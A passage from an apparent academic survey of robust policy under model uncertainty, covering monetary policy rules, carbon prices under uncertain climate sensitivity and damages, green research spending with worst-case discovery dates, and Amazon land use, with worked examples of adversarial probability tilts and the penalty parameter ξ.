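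Kuester and Wieland defended their choice of models on practical grounds. The ECB used all four, which suggested that each deserved some weight, and a central bank cannot suspend policy until economists agree on a better model. This is a good argument for including the four, but it does not show that they cover the main dangers. In all four, monetary policy has no long-run effect on output. All are linear approximations around a known normal state, so they have no lower limit on interest rates and no uncertainty about the economy's potential output. They also omit banks that can fail. The journal version, Kuester and Wieland (2010), appeared during the euro area's debt crisis, and the ECB's deposit rate reached zero two years later.

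One partial remedy is to try the chosen rule in models outside the list. Levin and Williams tested their equal-weight rules in five other models of the US economy. When the central bank cared about output, losses were 3% to 68% above the lowest possible in each model, which they considered reasonable. When it cared only about inflation and steady interest rates, losses were 26% to 200% above the lowest possible. But monetary policy works mainly through interest rates in all five models, as it did in the original three, so the test could not have revealed a mistake that all eight shared.

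## Carbon prices under uncertain climate sensitivity and damages

A government that sets a carbon tax has to plan for temperatures that no modern economy has experienced. Past data therefore rule out much less than they do for a central bank, which can check a model of inflation against decades of inflation. In *Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change*, Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2020) asked how much a cautious government should add to the tax for uncertainty about warming and its costs.

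The tax they calculated is the social cost of carbon, which is the harm that one more ton of emissions does to everyone, now and later, measured in today's money. If the harm is $200, a tax of $200 a ton makes emitters pay for it, and they will emit only where a ton is worth more than that to them. In symbols:

social cost of carbon = E[Σ e^(−δt) × welfare lost in year t because of the extra ton] / welfare from one more dollar today

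The rate δ, 1% a year in their model, reduces the weight on later years, and E is an average over possible futures. Economists have argued about δ for decades, but Barnett and colleagues concentrated on E, because someone has to choose the probabilities for that average. Their prices are per ton of carbon, and dividing them by 3.67 gives the price per ton of carbon dioxide.

### From emissions to damage

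Climate models are too large to put inside an economic model, but a simple rule approximates their results:

warming ≈ β × all the carbon emitted so far

Warming depends on the total carbon emitted, not on when people emitted it. In *Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy*, Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2021) combined nine models of how long carbon stays in the air with 16 models of how temperature responds to it. Across the 144 combinations, the warming from a burst of emissions peaked after about a decade and then stayed nearly level.

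The models disagree about β, the warming in degrees Celsius per trillion tons of carbon. In the set that the 2020 study used, the average was about 1.73, and 90% of the values were between 0.88 and 2.52. If the world emits 10 billion tons of carbon a year for 50 years, it will warm by about another 0.9°C at the average value, and by 0.4°C or 1.3°C at the two ends of that range. Barnett and colleagues call β the climate sensitivity, but climate scientists usually use that name for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.

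Economists know even less about what warming will cost. The economist William Nordhaus and a coauthor estimated a loss of about 2% of income at 3°C and found no evidence of a sudden worsening. Martin Weitzman thought that curves of this kind gave implausibly low losses at high temperatures. As Cai (2020), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, recounts, he proposed one that loses half of output at 6°C. Barnett and colleagues used a low curve close to Nordhaus's and a high curve that is, over some temperatures, even steeper than Weitzman's. With y for warming, the logarithm of damage on the low curve is

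γ₁y + ½γ₂y²

The high curve matches the other up to a threshold, then adds a term that grows with the square of the amount above it. Barnett and colleagues gave each curve a baseline probability of one half. They had no evidence for that split and wanted to see how caution would change it.

### The probabilities behind the price

The planner in Barnett and colleagues' model chooses emissions, investment and the search for new fossil fuels. The adversary may change the weights on the two curves and the distribution of β. They left the fear of misspecification for later work, so the planner faces only ambiguity about the curves and β.

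They set the penalty parameter, which they write ξ, at 1/4000. This number means little by itself, because it depends on the units of welfare and on the rest of the model. They saw no easy way to give it a "primitive interpretation", and so they looked at the probabilities it produced:

| Year | Weight on the low curve | Relative entropy from the baseline | Average sensitivity in a run with only the low curve |
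|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 1.80 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 1.86 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.026 | 1.89 |
| 75 | 0.46 | 0.112 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.197 | 1.93 |

The weight on the low curve stays constant for 50 years because the planner restrains emissions. This keeps temperatures in the range where the two curves agree, so the adversary gains nothing by favoring either one.

These changes look mild. An average sensitivity of 1.93 is only 0.4 standard deviations above the baseline of 1.73. Even someone who learned the true sensitivity would have a detection error probability of about 42%.

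The effect on the price is much larger. Barnett and colleagues took the emissions that the cautious planner would choose and valued the resulting harm under both the altered and the baseline probabilities. The difference between the two values, which they call the uncertainty component, was about half of the social cost of carbon.

### How a small shift can double a price

Part of the explanation is that harm rises faster than sensitivity. In a more sensitive climate, an extra ton causes more warming, and each further fraction of a degree does more damage because the world is already hotter. On the low curve, the harm from an extra ton therefore grows roughly with the square of β. The altered distribution for year 100 raises the average of β by 12% but the average of β² by 23%. It also raises the chance that β exceeds 2.52 from about 5% to 13%.

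The two uncertainties also compound each other. In a made-up example, an extra ton of emissions does $1,050 of harm if the climate is highly sensitive and the high damage curve is also right, and $50 otherwise.

| Sensitivity and damage curve | Harm from one more ton | Baseline probability | Altered probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, low | $50 | 40% | 33% |
| High, low | $50 | 10% | 8% |
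| Ordinary, high | $50 | 40% | 33% |
| High, high | $1,050 | 10% | 25% |

The expected harm is $150 under the baseline and $300 under the altered probabilities, so the uncertainty component is half of the price. Yet the weight on the low curve has fallen only from 50% to 42%, as it did in the study. The relative entropy is about 0.09, less than half of the study's figure for year 100. The change that matters is the rise from 10% to 25% in the chance of the bad combination, which anyone who inspected only the weights on the curves would miss.

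The study's figures follow the same pattern. Moving the weight on the low curve from 0.50 to 0.42 accounts for only about 0.013 of the total relative entropy of 0.197. Most of the total comes from making the climate more sensitive in the cases where the high curve is right. Barnett and colleagues plotted the sensitivity distribution for those cases separately, and by year 100 it has a pronounced second hump at high sensitivities. The hump comes from the damage threshold, not from climate science, because the adversary moves probability to sensitivities high enough to cross the threshold.

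Today's price adds up harm over the whole future, so it also depends on the altered probabilities at every later date. We can therefore infer very little from the weight of 0.50 in year 0 about how much caution affects that year's price.

Barnett and colleagues ran the model again with a planner who was sure of the high curve. Emissions and prices were quite similar to those in the main run. The planner in the main run therefore acts much as if the low curve had been ruled out, even though that curve still has a weight of 42% in the table after a century.

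### Should anyone have to believe it?

Barnett and colleagues wrote that the altered probability "is not meant to represent the beliefs of the social planner". They borrowed the mathematics from finance, which routinely uses probabilities that nobody believes. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of burning down this year, and its owner pays $4,000 to insure it for $200,000. That would be a fair price if the chance of fire were 2%. The owner can know that the chance is 1% and still reasonably pay this much, so the 2% expresses her willingness to pay rather than her belief. If the altered climate probabilities are of this kind, it is a mistake to ask whether anyone believes them.

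But Barnett and colleagues also used these probabilities to judge their choice of ξ, and cited Good's argument that a worst-case probability deserves careful inspection. If belief is irrelevant, it is unclear what the inspection could find.

The comparison with insurance is weaker than it looks because we could ask whether peace of mind was worth the $4,000 the homeowner paid, but the planner is imaginary. Barnett and colleagues chose ξ "for sake of illustration". If nobody checks the probabilities against beliefs, the doubled price depends on a degree of caution that nobody has measured.

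A government that wanted to charge $300 in the example could defend it in two ways. It could argue that 25% is a reasonable probability for the bad combination, in which case $300 is the expected harm and any ordinary planner would charge it. Or it could accept the 10% and argue that people should pay twice the expected harm to avoid a danger with unknown odds. Climate scientists and economists can assess the 25%, but the second argument is about values, which climate expertise won't settle.

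The belief test is worth keeping because it shows which argument the government needs. If experts find 25% absurd, the case for the tax depends entirely on the second argument, and the government should say so.

### Probabilities that move with the policy

Even someone willing to treat the altered probabilities as beliefs would have trouble holding them consistently. The weight on the low curve falls from 50% to 42% over a century in which the planner learns nothing. Barnett and colleagues left learning out, partly because decades of research had barely narrowed the range of estimates for climate sensitivity. The correct curve doesn't change over time, so a consistent person with no new evidence would give the low curve the same weight in year 100 as in year 0. The weight changes because it depends on cumulative emissions, which the planner controls. If the planner cut emissions faster, the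 weight would stay at 50% for longer.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledged that this makes the altered probabilities hard to judge by Good's standard. They described a remedy in which the adversary moves first and commits to one model for the whole future. If the exchange-of-order condition holds, that model is a proper worst case. But the probabilities they displayed are the ones that change with emissions.

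We guess that the proper model would have the climate become gradually more sensitive as carbon accumulates, because average sensitivity rises from 1.80 to 1.93 over a century in the run with only the low curve. Such a drift is not absurd, since thawing permafrost releases methane, which causes more warming. But the adversary distorts more in later years because more is at stake then, not because of anything known about permafrost. A climate scientist could judge whether the drift is credible if someone presented it as a claim about the climate.

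### Testing the feared climate against past data

The display gives no threshold below which ξ would be too small. Anderson, Brock and Sanstad (2016) set one in *Robust Consumption and Energy Decisions*, which became a book chapter in 2018. They estimated a model of the world economy and climate from data for 1952 to 2011. For each level of fear, they worked out how an adversary would distort warming, productivity and damages. They then multiplied these distortions by a scale factor, which they estimated from the same data. The factor is zero if the baseline is right and one if the feared model is right.

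If the estimate is near zero and its standard error is 1.19, there is about a 20% chance that the true factor is one or more. Anderson and colleagues treated this chance as the limit of reasonable fear. They described the method as in the spirit of detection error probabilities, which they could not compute reliably on ordinary workstations, but the two scales differ. A feared model at their 20% limit is 0.84 standard errors from the baseline, which gives a detection error probability of about 34% by the formula for the growth example. Their planner is therefore much less fearful than the investor whose worst case had a detection error probability of 10%.

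Anderson and colleagues applied the method to two planners who disagree about whether warming does any harm. The estimated damage coefficient is 0.30, with a standard error of 0.24, so that measure alone does not rule out zero. One planner believes the estimate, and the other, whom they call a denier, sets the coefficient at zero. When the planners have almost no doubt about their models, they choose completely different policies, and only the remaining fossil fuel reserves limit the denier's energy use. As doubt grows, the believer's plan hardly changes, while the denier cuts back sharply to hedge against being wrong. At the highest level of doubt in the paper's graphs, the two choose similar energy use in the first year. Anderson and colleagues suggested that people who disagree about climate damage might agree on policy if they all agreed to make their policies robust to errors in their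 models.

This idea is appealing, but it requires the denier to concede a fair amount. At that level of fear, the chance that the scale factor is one or more is only about 6%, so a denier who kept to the 20% limit would stop somewhat short of it. Anderson and colleagues also let the adversary raise the damage coefficient directly, by amounts based on its standard error. Their denier therefore thinks zero is the best guess but accepts that the data leave room for serious harm. If the adversary could only reweight the denier's own probabilities, it could not introduce harm that the denier considered impossible.

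The graphs show energy use, consumption and temperature when the baseline model is true. They do not show the climate under the worst-case model, so a denier who adopted the robust rule could not see how much damage it assumed.

### Is the premium large at all?

The believer's plan barely changed in that model, which suggests that doubt may add little for a planner who already expects damage. Jensen and Traeger (2022) reached the same conclusion about carbon prices in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, where aversion to ambiguity raised the optimal price by less than 1% in some cases and by 8% at a level of aversion they consider extreme. They advised practitioners to use their best-guess probabilities and ignore ambiguity, since the error would be small.

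Jensen and Traeger model a planner who uses a version of Nordhaus's DICE model and is unsure how much a doubling of carbon dioxide will eventually warm the planet. Each year she observes the temperature, revises her estimate and adjusts her policy. A coefficient measures how much more she dislikes this uncertainty than ordinary year-to-year variation in temperature. In a draft of the study, raising the coefficient from 0 to 80 increased the carbon price by less than $4 per ton.

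In *Pricing Climate Risk*, Jensen and Traeger offer two explanations for the large premia other economists had found. One is that some studies hold policy fixed. Millner, Dietz and Heal, in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, found that the premium can be very large in plausible cases, but in their model nobody responds if the climate turns out to be highly sensitive. Jensen and Traeger say the US government's usual method of calculating the cost of carbon makes the same assumption. They doubt that expecting future governments to ignore bad news is a good reason to tax carbon more heavily today.

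That is a reasonable doubt, but the small premium also depends on the world following the optimal path. At carbon levels far above the optimum, and with great uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the draft's premium at a coefficient of 80 reaches almost 150%. A government that expects its successors to act late should not rely on the 8% figure.

The other explanation is extreme aversion to ambiguity. Jensen and Traeger regard robust control as the limiting case in which this aversion is infinite and only the worst possibility counts. This does not describe Barnett and colleagues' planner very well, because an infinitely averse planner would give the low curve no weight once the curves diverge, and theirs still gives it 42% after a century. Their planner also chooses emissions optimally, so a fixed policy cannot explain their result either.

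A small part of the gap comes from definitions. Jensen and Traeger compare the prices that two planners would set, one averse to ambiguity and one not. Barnett and colleagues' uncertainty component compares two valuations of one planner's emissions. They report both measures for a version of their model in which warming slows economic growth:

| Year | Price without aversion | Price with aversion | Uncertainty component |
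|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $240 | $411 | $209 |
| 50 | $708 | $1,168 | $590 |
| 100 | $1,996 | $3,244 | $1,638 |

In year 0, the uncertainty component is $209, but aversion raises the price by only $171, because the cautious planner emits less and each ton therefore does less harm even at baseline probabilities. The $171 is a 71% increase, still far above 8%. Barnett and colleagues themselves distrust the price levels in this version, because the damage estimates rely heavily on hot, poor countries.

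More importantly, Jensen and Traeger's planner knows the damage curve, so uncertainty about damages doesn't multiply her uncertainty about sensitivity. She also learns, while Barnett and colleagues' planner does not. Both studies give sensitivity a normal distribution, which makes extreme values rare. Jensen and Traeger's version implies a 4% chance that carbon dioxide cools the planet. They note that scientists more often use distributions with fatter tails, which could increase the premium. In Barnett and colleagues' formula, a lognormal distribution would make the adversary's total infinite at any finite ξ, unless sensitivity or damage had an upper limit.

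Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen (2024), in *Discounting the Future*, added random climate disasters to a fairly standard model and found that ambiguity aversion strongly affects how much people would pay to avoid climate risk. The size of the premium is therefore still disputed.

Jensen and Traeger's equations suggest another reason why their premium is so small. Each year, the planner's aversion applies only to what the unknown sensitivity could change by the following year, which is one year's temperature and, slightly, her estimate of the sensitivity. These stakes are small, so even an aversion coefficient of 80 may barely alter her probabilities. Barnett and colleagues also adjust probabilities one step at a time, but they chose a ξ small enough to shift them noticeably.

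The altered probabilities would be a better way to compare the two planners than their aversion parameters, which are on different scales. Jensen and Traeger's price formula contains what they call pessimism weights, which multiply the baseline probabilities much as the exponential tilt does. The draft reports the resulting prices but not the reweighted distribution of sensitivity. If that distribution's average were 3.01°C instead of the baseline 3°C, the small premium would mean only that their planner is hardly pessimistic. An average of 4°C would be much more surprising, because it would show that a planner can fear a far more sensitive climate and still set nearly the same tax.

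## Spending on green research: a worst case of late discovery

A government that fears climate damage can burn less fossil fuel. It can also pay for research that might one day make fossil fuel unnecessary, although the money may achieve nothing for decades. In *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026) found that more doubt about the result makes their planner spend more on research, up to a point, although doubt might seem a reason to spend less. They show the planner's worst case and the resulting policies at two levels of fear, so we can ask whether the worst cases give any reason to prefer one level to the other.

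### Emissions, research and two surprises

The *Review of Financial Studies* has conditionally accepted Barnett and colleagues' study, which adds research to the choices a climate planner can make. World output starts at $85 trillion a year and warming at 1.1°C. The planner divides output among consumption, ordinary investment and research, and also decides how much carbon to emit. Emitting less than the economy would freely use costs this share of output:

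½ × (fraction of emissions cut)³

A 10% cut therefore costs only 0.05% of output, but ending emissions altogether would cost half of it.

A discovery, such as cheap nuclear fusion, would remove this cost at once. The yearly chance of a discovery starts at about 1.2% and is proportional to a stock of knowledge. Research adds to this stock with diminishing returns, so doubling the stock's growth rate takes four times the money. With the study's parameters, spending 0.63% of output makes knowledge grow by about 2% a year, and spending 3.34% makes it grow by about 4.7%.

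The other random event is news about damages. At some point between 1.5°C and 2.5°C of warming, the planner learns which of 20 damage curves is correct. The curves are identical up to the temperature at which the news arrives, then bend by different amounts. If the news arrives at 2°C, for example, warming of 3°C would reduce consumption by 2% to 17%, depending on the curve. The baseline gives all 20 curves the same probability.

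The adversary can alter the chances of both events, the weights on 144 estimates of how strongly carbon warms the planet, and the growth of capital and knowledge. For an event, it multiplies the yearly chance by

exp(−(welfare after the event − welfare before it)/ξ)

The worst case is again an exponential tilt. The adversary makes a discovery less likely, because a discovery raises welfare, and makes the most severe damage curves more likely. Both changes grow as ξ falls.

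### What the planner fears

Barnett and colleagues compare a planner without fear, for whom ξ is infinite, with planners whose ξ is .1 and .05:

| | No fear | ξ = .1 | ξ = .05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that discovery comes before the damage news | 60% | 47% | 22% |
| Average damage curvature | .167 | .211 | .274 |
| Average warming, °C per trillion tons of carbon | 1.86 | 1.89 | 1.95 |
| Research, share of output | 0.63% | 1.44% | 3.34% |
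| Social cost of global warming | 54.7 | 94.6 | 187.3 |
| Emissions, billion tons of carbon a year | 9.32 | 9.01 | 8.48 |

The social cost of global warming is the harm from extra warming, in trillions of dollars per degree. Multiplying it by the average warming response gives carbon prices of roughly $100, $180 and $365 a ton. Research spending rises from about $0.5 trillion a year to $1.2 trillion and then $2.8 trillion. Emissions fall by only 9% because they hardly respond to price in this model. Even for the most fearful planner, raising the price by 1% lowers emissions by less than 0.1%.

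The warming response changes least, and few climate scientists would object to an average of 1.95. Barnett and colleagues call its increase "quite modest" but the shift in damage curvature at ξ = .05 "quite extreme". If the damage news again arrives at 2°C, then at the average curvature 3°C of warming would cost 10% of consumption under the baseline, 12% under the milder worst case and 15% under the harsher one. The curvature cannot exceed .333, so an average of .274 means the milder curves get little probability. If the adversary's tilt were even across the 20 curves, the worst curve would have a probability of about 22% and the mildest about 0.2%, instead of 5% each.

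The fall from 60% to 22% is harder to interpret because the adversary responds to each planner's plan. The most fearful planner spends five times as much on research as the planner without fear, yet discovery comes first only 22% of the time in her worst case. The gap would presumably be larger if both planners spent the same amount.

In a simpler version of the model, where discovery is the only random event, the median wait for a discovery is 33 years under the baseline. The worst case lengthens it to 43 years at ξ = .1 and 66 years at ξ = .05. Engineers have pursued fusion power since the 1950s without completing a commercial plant, so a 66-year wait is not absurd for a technology of that kind. The 33-year baseline is itself weakly supported. Barnett and colleagues note that their parameters fit proposals for a carbon-neutral economy between 2050 and 2080, but those dates are mostly goals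 rather than forecasts.

Past data can test only one of the planner's main fears, the one about shocks to capital. At ξ = .05, the adversary lowers the average yearly shock to capital by 0.184 standard deviations, which gives a detection error probability of about 24% after 60 years. We have no comparable record for the date of a discovery that has never happened or for damage at temperatures nobody has measured, so we have to rely on judgment for those.

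The planner revises her research spending when she gets news about damages. In the simulations at ξ = .05, the median research share just before the news is 5.9% of output. Just after it, a tenth of the simulations have a share of 0.4% or less, and a tenth have 9.5% or more. The news changes emissions much less, lowering them by 10% to 12% at the median whether or not the planner is fearful.

### One doubt at a time

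To find out which fear matters most, Barnett and colleagues allowed the adversary to alter one part of the model at a time:

| What the adversary may alter | Research at ξ = .1 | Research at ξ = .05 | Cost of warming at ξ = .1 | Cost of warming at ξ = .05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63% | 0.63% | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Warming response | 0.63% | 0.64% | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| Damages | 0.67% | 0.71% | 57.1 | 59.5 |
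| Productivity of capital | 0.61% | 0.58% | 54.2 | 53.5 |
| Discovery | 1.23% | 2.23% | 84.2 | 133.4 |
| Everything | 1.44% | 3.34% | 94.6 | 187.3 |

Doubt about discovery has by far the largest effect, more than doubling the cost of warming at ξ = .05. Although this doubt concerns technology and not the climate, a later discovery means more decades of emissions and so more warming.

At ξ = .05, doubt about discovery on its own produces 59% of the total increase in research and a similar share of the increase in the cost of warming. Each of the other three doubts adds almost nothing on its own. The remaining 40% or so appears only when the planner has several doubts at once. Severe damages probably matter much more to a planner who also fears that the discovery will come late, since the world would then be exposed to them for longer. Results for pairs of doubts would show whether this is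 the reason, but Barnett and colleagues do not report them.

In this breakdown, a planner who doubts only the damages spends 0.71% of output on research, barely more than one with no doubts at all. The breakdown is therefore more useful than the worst-case probabilities alone, where the extreme shift in damages could suggest that the fearful planner's spending depends mainly on damages. A critic challenging the 3.34% should start with the date of discovery.

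However, the breakdown ranks only the doubts that the adversary is allowed to exploit, which leaves out doubt about how much output an economy would lose with neither fossil fuel nor a discovery. Barnett and colleagues assume it would lose half. They call this figure highly uncertain and also try 10%, which is closer to Nordhaus's work. At ξ = .05, switching to 10% cuts research spending from 3.16% of output to 0.64%. (This comparison uses a slightly different run of the model, so the starting figure is not exactly 3.34%.) With the 10% figure, even the most fearful planner spends only about as much as a planner with no fear does in the main version.

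More fear still leads to more research under either assumption, as Barnett and colleagues emphasize. But the cost of doing without fossil fuel affects the amount of research about as much as the whole range of fear they consider, and the adversary cannot change that cost, which is the kind of gap that worried Sims.

### Why fear raises research and then lowers it

Fear can either raise or lower spending on research, as a small example shows. Suppose climate change does 1 unit of harm a year until a discovery ends it. The chance of discovery is 2% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 1% a year. Without fear, the present value of the expected harm is 1/(0.01 + 0.02), or about 33 units, so an immediate discovery would save that much.

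With an adversary, the harm H solves

0.01H + 0.02ξ(1 − exp(−H/ξ)) = 1

As ξ falls, the planner counts less on a discovery, and H rises toward 100, its value if no discovery ever comes. The prize for a discovery therefore grows because the alternative looks worse. But the planner also becomes more pessimistic about winning the prize. The value of making discovery slightly more likely combines both effects:

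ξ(1 − exp(−H/ξ)) / (0.01 + feared yearly chance of discovery)

| ξ | Feared yearly chance | Harm that an immediate discovery would avert | Value of a slightly higher chance, relative to no fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 2% | 33 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.85% | 43 | 1.39 |
| 30 | 0.37% | 51 | 1.62 |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 80 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Almost zero | 90 | 0.45 |

At moderate levels of fear, the growing prize has the larger effect. This cannot continue as fear keeps rising, because the numerator is always less than ξ. A planner whose ξ is close to zero sees almost no value in research, however much harm a discovery would avert, because she expects the adversary to cancel nearly all of the research's effect.

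Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern in the version of their model where discovery is the only random event:

| ξ | ∞ | .10 | .05 | .01 | .009 | .008 | .007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, share of output | 0.75% | 1.51% | 2.83% | 2.88% | 2.43% | 2.00% | 1.55% |

They report no values between .05 and .01, so the peak may be higher than 2.88%. In slides that share the study's title, Hansen (2025) extended an earlier version of this table down to .005. At that value, research spending is 0.7% of output, slightly less than the 0.8% that a planner without fear would spend.

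In their model, a more fearful planner values a discovery more because it also ends most of the planner's uncertainty. Afterward the economy emits no carbon, so it no longer matters how severe the damages from further warming would have been. An investment whose payoff remained uncertain after it succeeded would be less attractive. Barnett and colleagues illustrate this with an investor who decides when to pay a fixed cost for an uncertain project. Fear makes her commit sooner if the project pays a single known sum when she commits, but wait longer if it pays an uncertain income from then on.

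This limits how far the result applies to real research programs. A new reactor design may turn out to be expensive, unpopular or slow to build, and a planner would still have those doubts after the discovery. The study includes a version with two successive breakthroughs, in which research spending is 1.2% of output without fear and 3.5% at ξ = .05, but the last breakthrough still removes the need for fossil fuel completely.

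### Would a believer spend the money?

Barnett and colleagues present their adjusted probabilities as beliefs that would justify the robust plan, provided the minimax theorem applies. The probabilities they display do not appear to justify the plan's research spending.

Research raises the chance of discovery, whereas the wall in the flood example reduced only the harm from a flood, not its chance. Halving the chance of discovery carries a larger penalty for the adversary when that chance is high, because data would reveal the change sooner. Research therefore increases the penalty for the adversary's interference by raising the baseline chance. The robust planner counts this as a benefit of research, but a person who simply believes the worst case does not, because they have no adversary to penalize.

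At ξ = 30 in the small example, the robust planner values a slightly higher chance of discovery at 1.62 times what a planner without fear would. Someone who believes the same worst case thinks any improvement in the chance is only 18% of what the baseline implies. She would value it at 0.88 times what the planner without fear would, so she would spend less on research than that planner.

The same extra benefit appears in Barnett and colleagues' formula for the value of research. Where an ordinary planner would count the welfare gain from a discovery, the robust planner counts

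ξ(exp(gain/ξ) − 1)

which is always larger. If the adversary halves the chance of discovery, it is 44% larger. The study does not report how much a believer would spend in the full model, so we don't know whether she would spend less than a planner without fear, or only less than the robust one.

Other beliefs could justify the robust plan. In the small example, someone would have to think that discovery is as unlikely as the worst case implies, but that extra research improves the odds nearly twice as much as in that case. An energy scientist could assess this belief, but the study's graphs show a different one. Anyone applying Good's test here should therefore first check that a person who expected a late discovery would choose the plan, and then ask whether a late discovery is plausible.

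### Can the worst case settle the choice of ξ?

Barnett and colleagues decline to choose a value for ξ. They write that it belongs to the planner's preferences, and that researchers should not impose a particular level of aversion on society. In slides from May 2026, they again call it a "preference parameter". But they also offer the altered probabilities as a way to judge whether a value is plausible, as they do with their carbon-price model.

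They do not reject any value on those grounds. They describe the damage shift at ξ = .05 as quite extreme in the main text, but in an appendix they call the distortions at both .1 and .05 ones "we view as reasonable". A shift can be both if "extreme" only means large, but the study doesn't explain what would make a shift unreasonable.

The appendix adds a check based on the safe interest rate, which is 2.3% without fear, 2.6% at ξ = .1 and 2.8% at ξ = .05. All three are within the range economists consider normal, so the check does not favor any of them. It also uses a one-month rate, which is very weak evidence of whether a planner's fears for the next 66 years are sensible.

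An analyst could therefore choose ξ to suit a policy and still claim to have inspected the worst case. To support a large research program, the analyst could pick .05, publish the graph in which the average warming response rises from 1.86 to 1.95, and describe the planner's fears as mild. To support a smaller program, the analyst could pick .1 and cite the damage curves at .05 as proof that greater fear is unreasonable. The two programs differ by about $1.6 trillion a year.

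The study makes it harder for an analyst who reports everything to make one worst-case assumption look milder without changing the others, because the same ξ controls the dates of both events, the damage curves and the productivity of capital. Barnett and colleagues publish all of these results and their code. The change in the warming response is reassuring, but it is not an independent check, because a separate penalty controls it. They adjusted that penalty so that the initial increase in the average matched a run in which the adversary could distort the temperature equation directly.

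Inspection could be more useful at the extreme settings, for which Barnett and colleagues show no probabilities. At ξ = .05, the median wait for a discovery is twice as long as under the baseline. The yearly chance of discovery rises as knowledge accumulates, so the adversary must have cut it by more than half on average to double the wait. At ξ = .01, the exponent in the adversary's formula is at least five times as large as at .05, because ξ is a fifth as large and the gain from a discovery grows with fear. The adversary would then leave roughly 1/32 of the baseline chance or less. At ξ = .005, where research finally drops below its level without fear, the adversary would leave about a thousandth.

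Hardly anyone would accept a worst case in which a well-funded research program has so little effect. Barnett and colleagues say that research increases over an "interesting" range of ξ and falls only in "extreme" cases. They seem to have chosen this range by judgment, but this rough calculation supports it. Good's test would probably rule out every setting at which more fear lowers research and leave open the choice between .1 and .05.

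To narrow the choice further, someone would have to judge the probabilities without knowing which policy those probabilities support. For example, a panel of energy researchers could state the longest median wait they find credible for a given research budget, and climate economists could do the same for the damage curves. If the energy researchers accepted 43 years but not 66, they would rule out a ξ of .05. If they accepted 66 years but the economists rejected the damage curves at .05, no single ξ could represent both judgments, and the planner would need separate penalties for late discovery and climate damage. The analyst would also have to agree in advance to accept the result, even if it cut the research budget by more than half.

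## Land use in the Brazilian Amazon: a worst case with many uncertain quantities

The planner in the green-research study had a handful of fears, each simple enough to graph, but a planner for the Brazilian Amazon has thousands, because nobody knows exactly how much carbon the forest holds at each place or how much the land there would earn from cattle. *Carbon prices, forest conservation and reforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (Assunção, Hansen and colleagues, 2026, forthcoming in the *Journal of Political Economy*) divides the region into 1,043 sites and computes a worst case that covers both quantities at every site. The study's prices are per ton of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases.

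### Cattle or forest

Each site is a square about 67.5 km across. Ranchers use about 85% of the cleared land that is still in use, so the planner's choice is between cattle and forest. Each year the planner decides how much land to clear and how much to let regrow at every site. The value of a plan, discounted at 2% a year, is

cattle sales − emissions price × net emissions − cost of changing land use

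Clearing a hectare releases all its carbon at once. A former pasture needs about 15 years of regrowth to recover half its carbon and a century to recover 99%. Cattle add about 2.1 tons of emissions per hectare a year.

The study estimates that, at a place with average climate and location, a hectare of old forest holds about 507 tons, and a hectare of pasture yields cattle worth about $57 a year, or $2,860 over all future years. If the pasture regrows into forest, it captures the equivalent of 351 tons today, after discounting later tons at 2% a year, and another 105 tons from cattle are avoided. If we ignore the cost of switching, forest is the better use when the emissions price is above $2,860/456, or about $6.30 a ton. Near that price, a modest error in the cattle estimates could change the decision.

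### From measurements to a baseline

Nobody has measured both yields at every site. For cattle, Assunção and colleagues used the 2017 agricultural census, which gives sales per hectare of pasture for 466 of the region's 540 municipalities. For carbon, they used satellite estimates for almost 894,000 small patches of forest uncleared since at least 1985. They then regressed each yield on climate and location, with an adjustment for each river basin or block of sites to capture regional differences. These regressions fill the gaps in the data, and the uncertainty in their coefficients gives the baseline distribution.

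The regressions also link errors across sites. If they overstate the effect of rainfall on cattle at one site, they overstate it at every site. The 2,086 yields therefore depend on only about 166 unknown numbers. In *Climate and Economics*, a set of slides on an earlier version with just 13 uncertain coefficients, Scheinkman (2024) explains that computing time depends heavily on the number of unknowns.

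### Sampling instead of graphing

The worst case is the usual exponential tilt, which here multiplies the baseline probability of each possible set of 166 numbers by exp(−value of the plan/ξ). Rescaling these products to sum to one requires the plan's value for every possible set. With only ten values for each number, there would be 10¹⁶⁶ sets.

Bayesian statisticians have a similar problem when they multiply a prior by the likelihood of their data, and they solve it by drawing samples. Assunção and colleagues can use the same software because they treat the tilt as if it were the likelihood of extra data. The sampler moves like a ball rolling over a landscape where lower ground is more probable. Repeated random pushes send it to new places, and it visits each area in proportion to its probability.

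The plan and the worst case depend on each other, so the calculation alternates between them:

1. Find the best plan for the current average yields.
2. Draw 4,000 samples from the worst case for that plan, and average the yields in them.
3. Move the current averages a quarter of the way toward the new ones.
4. Repeat until no site's average changes by more than 0.5%.

The first step needs only the average yields because any given plan's value changes in proportion to each yield. The robust plan is therefore the ordinary best plan for someone who believes the worst-case averages.

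This worst case is also easier to hold as a belief than the climate probabilities that shifted as emissions accumulated, because the adversary chooses the yields once, at the start, and they stay fixed. But this simpler setup also means the planner never learns about the yields from later data.

### What the planner fears at each carbon price

Assunção and colleagues consider a payment from abroad for each net ton captured, in addition to the emissions price that Brazil applies. They graph the worst case at payments of zero and $15, with ξ set to 1. For each payment, they show the baseline and worst-case distributions at the site where the cattle yield shifts most and at the site where the carbon yield shifts most. They also map all 1,043 sites, ranked by relative entropy.

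Without payments, the planner mainly fears that cattle will earn less than expected. The worst case also shifts carbon yields slightly upward, since clearing does more harm if the forest holds more carbon. With payments of $15, the planner wants to regrow forest and fears that it will absorb too little carbon, while cattle yields matter much less. At many sites, the distributions hardly change.

The study shows the shifts only as curves, but its totals allow a rough estimate of their size. Without payments, the fearful planner expects cattle output worth $285 billion under the worst case, while a planner without fear expects $376 billion from slightly less land. Worst-case cattle yields are therefore probably about a quarter lower, although some of the difference may come from farming different sites. At a payment of $25, the two planners use the land in almost the same way, and the fearful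 one expects to capture about 2% less carbon over 30 years, so worst-case carbon yields must be only about 2% lower on average.

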